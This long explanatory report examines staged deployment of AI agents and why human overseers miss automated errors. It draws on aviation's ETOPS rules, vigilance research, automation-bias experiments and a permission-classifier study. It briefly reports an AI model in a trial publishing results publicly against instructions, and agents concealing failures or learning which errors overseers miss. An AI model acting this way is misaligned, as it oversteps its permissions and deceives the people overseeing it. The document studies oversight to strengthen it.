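Waiting for better evidence is risky too. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The shop faces this dilemma if it dismisses its clerks. A year later it understands the agent's mistakes much better, but nobody is left to take over the queue.

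Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A staged rollout follows this advice only if the organisation keeps what it needs to go back, such as trained clerks, the old software and contracts it can end. The evidence from one stage also has to arrive before the next stage starts. A developer that replaces its model every few months may still be gathering evidence about the old model after the new one is in use.

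### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

In aviation, lessons from lower-risk use did carry over. For decades, American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, because a plane that loses one engine must reach a runway on the other. The restriction made sense for piston engines, which still failed about once every 4,000 flight hours in 1952, according to DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a history of the rules. Jet engines were much more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by allowing exceptions in steps, under a scheme known as ETOPS, originally for "extended-range" flights by two-engine planes. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the scheme into permanent regulations, recounts the steps:

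| First allowed | Furthest from an airport | Evidence needed under the later guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | No minimum experience for the airline |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; the airline has flown the same aircraft and engines for a year |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; the airline has flown 120-minute routes for a year |
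| 2000 | 207 minutes | Existing 180-minute approval; North Pacific only, when conditions prevent a normal 180-minute flight |

The FAA approved each combination of aircraft and engine separately, normally after at least 250,000 engine-hours of service, though it could accept equivalent evidence in place of some of this experience. At the shutdown rate allowed under the 180-minute standard, 250,000 hours would include about five shutdowns, so the FAA could measure the rate instead of inferring it from a clean record. Investigators looked for the causes of the shutdowns, and the remedies became conditions of approval. When the first transatlantic ETOPS flight left Boston for Paris in February 1985, eleven FAA representatives were on board watching the engine readings.

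Longer routes required better engines because, if one engine stopped, the other had to keep running for longer. At the 120-minute standard, the chance that the second engine will stop within two hours of the first is about 1 in 10,000. At the 180-minute standard, the chance that it will stop within three hours is about 1 in 17,000, so the stricter standard more than made up for the longer flight to safety.

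These figures depend on the engines failing independently, but the same maintenance mistake could disable both. The maintenance rules therefore restrict doing the same work on both engines during one visit. To prepare for failures that would happen anyway, the FAA also required at least three independent electrical generators and enough fire suppression for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. In 2003 the crew of a United Airlines Boeing 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific, flew for 177 minutes on the other and landed safely in Hawaii.

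ETOPS flights rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had crashed because of a danger the rules addressed. He excluded several crashes that he attributed to other causes, such as pilot error.

Four conditions made evidence from shorter routes useful for longer ones:

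- Engineers understood the failure mechanism. An engine stops for a physical reason, which they can usually find by examining it.
- The same engines flew both kinds of route, and being far from an airport doesn't make an engine more likely to stop.
- Shutdowns were common enough across the fleet for the FAA to measure their rate.
- Manufacturers and airlines had to report problems, and the FAA could withdraw its approval if the rate rose.

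Even so, small samples could mislead. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service, one of its engine types had a shutdown rate seven times the 180-minute limit. That engine type had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and its rate fell below the limit once the first one dropped out of the twelve-month average.

The FAA later approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute routes from its first day in service, in 1995. Boeing had to meet other requirements in place of a service record. It had to show that the design avoided earlier causes of failure, put an engine through 3,000 flight cycles and an aircraft through 1,000, and report later problems promptly. DeSantis thinks this worked because manufacturers had brought new engines into service many times and knew how to reproduce the conditions in tests. European regulators initially offered only 120 minutes. They wanted 20,000 hours of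 service before allowing 180 minutes, and 50,000 hours for the one engine that wasn't derived from an existing design.

By contrast, decades of engine records were no guide to the reliability of the Boeing 787's new kind of battery. Boeing designed the plane for ETOPS from the start, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries.

### Applying the conditions to AI

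The same four conditions give a rough test of whether an AI system's record at one stage is evidence about the next. A modest extension of the refund agent does fairly well, while a new general-purpose model with wider access does not:

| Condition | Refund agent, limit raised from €50 to €500 | New general-purpose model with wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure mechanism | Partly: forged receipts, misread policies | Often not |
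| Same system in similar conditions | Yes, until an update or a change in fraud | No |
| Measurable failure rate | Yes, with random audits | For common errors, but not for rare disasters |
| Compulsory reporting | If the shop requires it | Depends on the law and the developer |

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An airline kept the same engines when it flew longer routes, whereas an AI developer often changes the system and extends its use at the same time. Where possible, the developer should make these changes one at a time.

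OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes that AI companies adopt shared capability thresholds. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This resembles the FAA's steps, but the proposal has no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. The proposal favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures capability, whereas the FAA counted the failures it wanted to prevent. Perplexity could therefore help decide when a developer must provide evidence of safety, but it cannot serve as that evidence.

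Some safeguards may carry over even when the system's track record doesn't. Logging is the most likely to, since a payment system can record a €5,000 refund the same way as a €50 one. The agent must not be able to alter the log, and reviewers need to read entries together as well as individually. In its internal trial, OpenAI found that steps that looked acceptable one at a time could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

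An access limit should carry over if something outside the agent enforces it and it would hold against a more capable or persistent agent. Some of OpenAI's restrictions had held partly because earlier models gave up. Moving to the next stage of deployment also often means relaxing the limit that made the previous stage safe. When the shop raises the limit on each refund, it can compensate by adding a daily cap on total refunds.

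Whether rollback works depends on what the agent has done. The shop can restore last week's software at any stage, but that won't recover money a fraudster has already spent. During OpenAI's trial, the model published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only internally. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and later used them.

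The shop should be slower to trust human review at a new stage than its other safeguards. A clerk who catches 90% of wrong €50 refunds may face better forgeries and longer case files at €5,000, with less time for each. Before raising the limit, the shop should repeat its seeded tests with errors as hard to catch as those it expects at €5,000.

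## Why people miss the errors of machines they supervise

A clerk may approve a wrong refund because it looks just like a correct one, or may doubt it and approve it anyway. Psychologists separate these two failures with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether a signal is present.

Suppose each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the clerk. Wrong proposals arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because an honest customer may send a blurred receipt and a fraudster may send a perfect one. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the difference between the two groups' average suspicion, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the clerk objects.

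### One clerk, three criteria

Take 1,000 proposals, 5 of them wrong. Let suspicion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for correct proposals and 2 for wrong ones, so that *d*′ = 2. Moving only the criterion gives these averages:

| Clerk objects when suspicion exceeds | Wrong proposals stopped (of 5) | Correct proposals rejected (of 995) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
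| 1 | 4.2 | 158 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 23 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 16% |

The clerk is equally good at telling correct proposals from wrong ones in every row. Ordering the clerk in the bottom row to be stricter could raise the number of errors caught from 0.8 to 4.2, but more than 150 additional customers would lose a valid refund. If better records raised *d*′ to 3 instead, a clerk with the middle criterion would catch 4.2 errors and reject only 23 correct proposals.

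The best row depends on what each mistake costs. Moving from the middle row to the top one stops 1.7 more errors but rejects 135 more correct proposals. The top row therefore costs least of the three only if a missed error costs more than about 79 times as much as a wrongly refused refund. A clerk who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would object even less often than in the bottom row, and would stop about one error in twenty. A clerk may therefore catch few errors because they have adapted sensibly to errors being rare and to a manager who hears from every refused customer but never from an overpaid one.

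### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, British aircrew searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more German submarines the longer their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like display for occasional double steps of its pointer, and published the results in 1948. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book that applies this research to tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

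Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. This is discouraging for AI providers that hope to counter automation bias by displaying a warning.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity falls. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported the view that this reluctance develops because people expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate. More recent work suggests that some of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact, or comes from lapses in which people stop paying attention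 altogether. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. In the refund shop, these studies apply more closely to a clerk watching a live list than to one who has to decide each case.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect. The frequency of each kind of target also seems to matter. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk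 who stops most wrong refunds may still miss most cases of an unusual fraud.

When targets are rare, people usually detect a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, takes this as a sign that people require more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. However, the result relies on self-reports, and a target in one of every 10 displays is far more common than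 an error in one of every 200 refunds.

Some misses may be slips by someone who has pressed the same button hundreds of times. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button would help a clerk who notices the mistake a second too late, but not one who wasn't paying attention.

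### Complacency and losing track

Overseers who have other work may look at the machine less. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied.

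When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that a shop should not ask its clerk to answer the telephone while supervising the agent. But removing other duties may not be enough. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer in scans.

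An overseer who does notice a failure must also understand the situation, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and found that when it failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they went from actively doing the task to passively receiving information. The loss depended heavily on how much control people kept. A clerk who only watches an agent settle refunds may not learn, as she would by settling them herself, that a courier lost a vanload of parcels on Tuesday. She then can't judge whether twenty similar claims are fraud.

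### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when engineers automate an industrial plant and leave its operator to handle whatever goes wrong. Operators lose skill because they no longer practise, yet they must take over when the plant is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual. They also need time to learn what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but nobody has that time in an emergency.

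A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued from other people's studies and from experience in plants, and she sometimes went further than the evidence. For example, she cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but his watchers still detected most signals after their performance declined.

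She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most operator training. This matters for staged deployment. Suppose the refund agent starts supervised use with 100 wrong proposals per 1,000 and later improves to 5, while the clerk's catch rate falls from the top row of the table to the bottom. At first the clerk stops 84 errors and 16 get through. Later the clerk stops fewer than one, but only about 4 get through. The shop's results have improved almost fourfold even though the clerk now catches few of the agent's errors. The shop may not notice the clerk's decline until it raises the refund limit or fraudsters find a new trick, and by then the 84% catch rate it measured is badly out of date.

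Staff turnover makes this worse. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Field studies have looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors. Clerks who join the shop after the agent arrives may never have settled a refund unaided, so they need practice on cases where they can't see the agent's answer.

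Bainbridge opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Mistakes that a manager plants carry the same risk. The shop can reduce that risk by telling clerks afterwards which mistakes were planted, as baggage-screening software does.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

The agent's proposal can influence the clerk even when the clerk disagrees with it. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune spin, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. This effect, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen, is called anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents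 Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are likewise more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

If the agent proposes €40 for a scratched lamp, the clerk may cut that to €35 without considering whether the scratch is worth only €15. The shop's log then records an override, although the clerk's figure is still close to the agent's.

### Weak and strong automation bias

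Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias according to how the overseer treats contrary evidence. An overseer with weak automation bias follows the system without checking the available evidence, while one with strong automation bias sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, an agent might recommend a refund for a parcel reported lost when the courier's record shows a signature. A clerk with weak bias approves the refund without opening the record. A clerk with strong bias sees the signature but still approves the refund because the agent is usually right.

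During the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the American Patriot missile system accepted its classification of aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The system shot down a British and an American plane, killing three aircrew.

Deferring to a better judge is often sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert dropped an independent view for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong bias, but the experts couldn't know in advance which switches would make their estimates worse, and the two totals are fairly close.

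They reply that trust is excessive when the system's reliability doesn't warrant it, however unsure of themselves people feel. If so, it seems fairer to judge the experts on all 67 switches than on the 38 failures alone. A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 gives clearer support. Among players who thought another player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when given no advice, compared with 44% when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as an AI's. Advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference.

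Jovchevski and colleagues assign blame differently for weak and strong automation bias. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, which in high-stakes work can be a moral failure. With strong bias, people give up the judgement their job requires. Neither criticism applies if the overseer had no realistic chance to check. Analysts using Lavender, an Israeli military system that listed potential targets, sometimes spent only seconds on each one. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore classify wrongful killings involving the system as wrongful use or malicious misuse rather than automation bias.

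The remedies differ too. If a clerk never opens the courier's record, the shop could show it beside each proposal or assign fewer cases. Those changes won't help a clerk who has already read the record, who needs to know which kinds of case the agent gets wrong and must be free to overrule it. The shop can get a rough idea of which problem it has by logging whether clerks opened the record before approving a seeded error. The log can't show whether they understood what they read, and researchers have little evidence on whether people who look at the relevant information and still miss an error discount what they see or fail to absorb it.

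### Sharing responsibility with a machine

In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. A clerk may likewise assume that the agent has checked the receipt, while the agent's developers assume that the clerk will, though the experiment did not test whether people treat software like another bystander. The finding applies directly to a second human reviewer. Two clerks who each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but they will miss more if each relies on the other.

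Overseers may also follow a system to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many respondents did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their personal and professional risk. Training overseers to be sceptical won't change that incentive.

The blame can also fall on a person who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. If the shop gives a clerk ten seconds per case and the clerk approves a forged €5,000 claim, the log shows the clerk's name beside the loss. Blaming the clerk would also make the evidence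 from that stage misleading, because the shop would record the error as carelessness and keep a review process that nobody could carry out.

### Whether AI agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They contend that developers design agents around completing tasks, and leave users to approve a stream of actions too long and fast to follow. The user also wants the task finished, which makes the user a poor person to stop it. Over time, they argue, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their support for this varies:

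| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| People who approve many routine steps stop paying close attention (approval fatigue) | Largely people's own accounts |
| Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its stated plan | Research on developers who supervise coding agents |
| Sustained AI use weakens critical thinking | Studies of AI use more broadly; the brain measurements come from essay writing |
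| Training on users' approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Argument |
| Agents may learn which failures their overseers won't notice | Argument, although research has found agents concealing failures |

The evidence makes it plausible that the design of agents causes lasting damage to people's ability to oversee them, but doesn't show that it does. Testing this would require following overseers for months while they used different designs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI.

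Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that people evaluate the results a search engine returns but authorise the actions an agent takes, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The tasks do differ in this way, but both sides are still predicting whether people will adapt.

Their most worrying claim is that training on a supervisor's approvals can create a feedback loop. A clerk in the bottom row of the earlier table approves about four of every five wrong proposals. If the shop retrained its agent on that clerk's decisions and treated every approval as a correct answer, the training data would mark most of the agent's errors as correct. If short, confident summaries win approval more often, retraining would also make them more common, even if they hide details the clerk needs. This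 could happen without anyone at the shop intending it. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore let developers train on approvals only if someone audits those approvals against an independent measure of how well oversight is working. The shop could use the clerk's catch rate on seeded errors.

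## Experiments on whether people catch automated errors

In the 1990s, psychologists planted errors in flight simulators and measured how often people caught them. More recent experiments use mammograms, school grades and the commands that AI agents ask permission to run. The share of errors that people stopped has ranged from one in seven to two in three, partly because the tasks differ so much.

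### Students in a flight simulator

Someone who misses a problem that the computer didn't flag might have missed it without the computer too. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

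Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were easy to notice for anyone looking. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

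The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. The real figure was 94% for each, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain this result. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of the wrong ones, though perhaps only because they had noticed more of them.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores, from 83.7 correct responses per 100 events to 88.7. With it, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If students had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have stopped improving their scores once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which they wouldn't be on a real flight.

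Experienced pilots also followed a false warning in trials described in Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators would show an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article doesn't give the number of pilots, but the mismatch between their answers and their actions is a good reason not to judge overseers by how carefully they say they check.

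### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images and deciding what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
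|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. That group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

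The radiologists didn't rate the same images unaided, so some of the 12 may simply have been hard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. A real product that was wrong on 30% of images would also probably lose its users' trust.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included the commercial AI system and the unaided comparison that had been missing. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms on healthy women.

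Without AI, the median reader flagged 71% of the 14 cancers. When readers used AI that flagged none of these cancers, the figure fell to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

False alarms had the opposite effect from the one expected from automation bias. Readers correctly cleared only 21% of the 14 healthy women without AI, but 39% when the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious. The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, shows a normal mammogram on which the marks scored only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

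Both results could also be explained by readers becoming more reluctant to flag anything by the AI round, which always came second. Such readers would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. In signal detection terms, their criterion would have moved while their sensitivity stayed the same. A 32-point fall seems large for such a change, but a study in which half the readers started with the AI would test this explanation better than the one by Taib and colleagues, which they call a pilot.

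A week after that study appeared, *Radiology* published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. In the 2026 commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane accepts both results and concludes that hospitals need to evaluate the doctor and the AI as a pair. The two findings are compatible because people can do better on average with a system while catching fewer of its mistakes, as when the flight simulator's aid raised students' scores.

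In another recent experiment, in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Even the most experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study did much worse.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a trial from the summer of 2025 involving 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate an AI system's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

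Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

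These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group's scores on the flawed cases were lower by roughly twice as much, or 23 to 28 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also didn't include doctors working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

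### Pathologists and a real AI's mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, so the mistakes they saw were real instead of planted. The system was highly accurate on about half the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. The experts sometimes dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

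Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 switches from a right answer to a wrong one divided by all 560 AI-assisted estimates. This rate can't be compared with the students' 65% to judge who was more careful, because the 560 estimates include those on which the AI was right, whereas the 65% covers only wrong instructions. The rate at which people catch errors should be calculated only from cases where the automated advice was wrong.

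Some of the 38 may not be automation bias. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert may give different answers after looking at the same image twice. No group did both rounds unaided, so there is no way to know how many of these switches, or of the 29 that helped, would have happened anyway.

The evidence for anchoring is more informative because it uses the size of every estimate. When the expert's first estimate was the same, an AI estimate 10 points higher went with a final answer about 4.4 points higher. The expert's own first estimate had slightly more influence, at about 5.5 points for every 10. Under the countdown, the AI's influence rose from 4.1 to 4.8 points for every 10. The experts also moved towards poor advice, but less far.

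Time pressure didn't increase the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

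### Teachers correcting a grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of being told that a judgement came from a machine. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct answers, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient for those who saw only one, where it was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

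The experiment measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Average error when it came from a colleague | Average error when it came from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. The estimated effect was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under a colleague's grade, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference in averages was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference, though that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 0.41 points). A combined analysis did find that the label's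 effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

The table also shows a larger difference between lenient and harsh proposals. Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the proposal was too lenient, whether it came from AI or a person. Perhaps they were unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10. A refund clerk might also correct one kind of mistake more readily than the other, so the shop should plant both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals and calculate a catch rate for each.

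Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explains the result for harsh grades in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

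The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but some of the differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that familiarity with technology didn't protect teachers from the effect. Since the correct grade was almost stated on the page, the experiment measures teachers' reluctance to overrule a visible mistake, not how well they find hidden ones. No real student's grade depended on their answers.

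### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In "auto mode", an AI model called a classifier makes these decisions instead and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that auto mode would become the standard setting on several subscription plans. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on how well people make the same approval decisions.

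Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier on the same commands.

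The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the tester blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in the rest:

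| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier both had to approve a command before it ran, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only slightly more than the 89.0% the classifier catches alone, but far more than the 13.6% a person catches alone.

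The person contributes even less than the 13.6% catch rate suggests. If testers and classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 that got past the classifier, or about 16. The combined catch rate would then have been

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 90.5%.

They actually blocked 6 of the 116, or about 5%. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than one time in a hundred. The most likely reason is that commands the classifier labeled harmless also tended to look harmless to people, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

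This calculation applies to people who have to approve a long series of mostly harmless commands. It doesn't show how many errors a person would catch if the classifier handled the routine commands and passed on only the doubtful ones.

### How far to trust the experiment

With 1,053 testers, the 95% margin of error around 13.6% is only about 2 percentage points. A more serious concern is that the testers differed from ordinary users. They had no stake in the code, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much damage.

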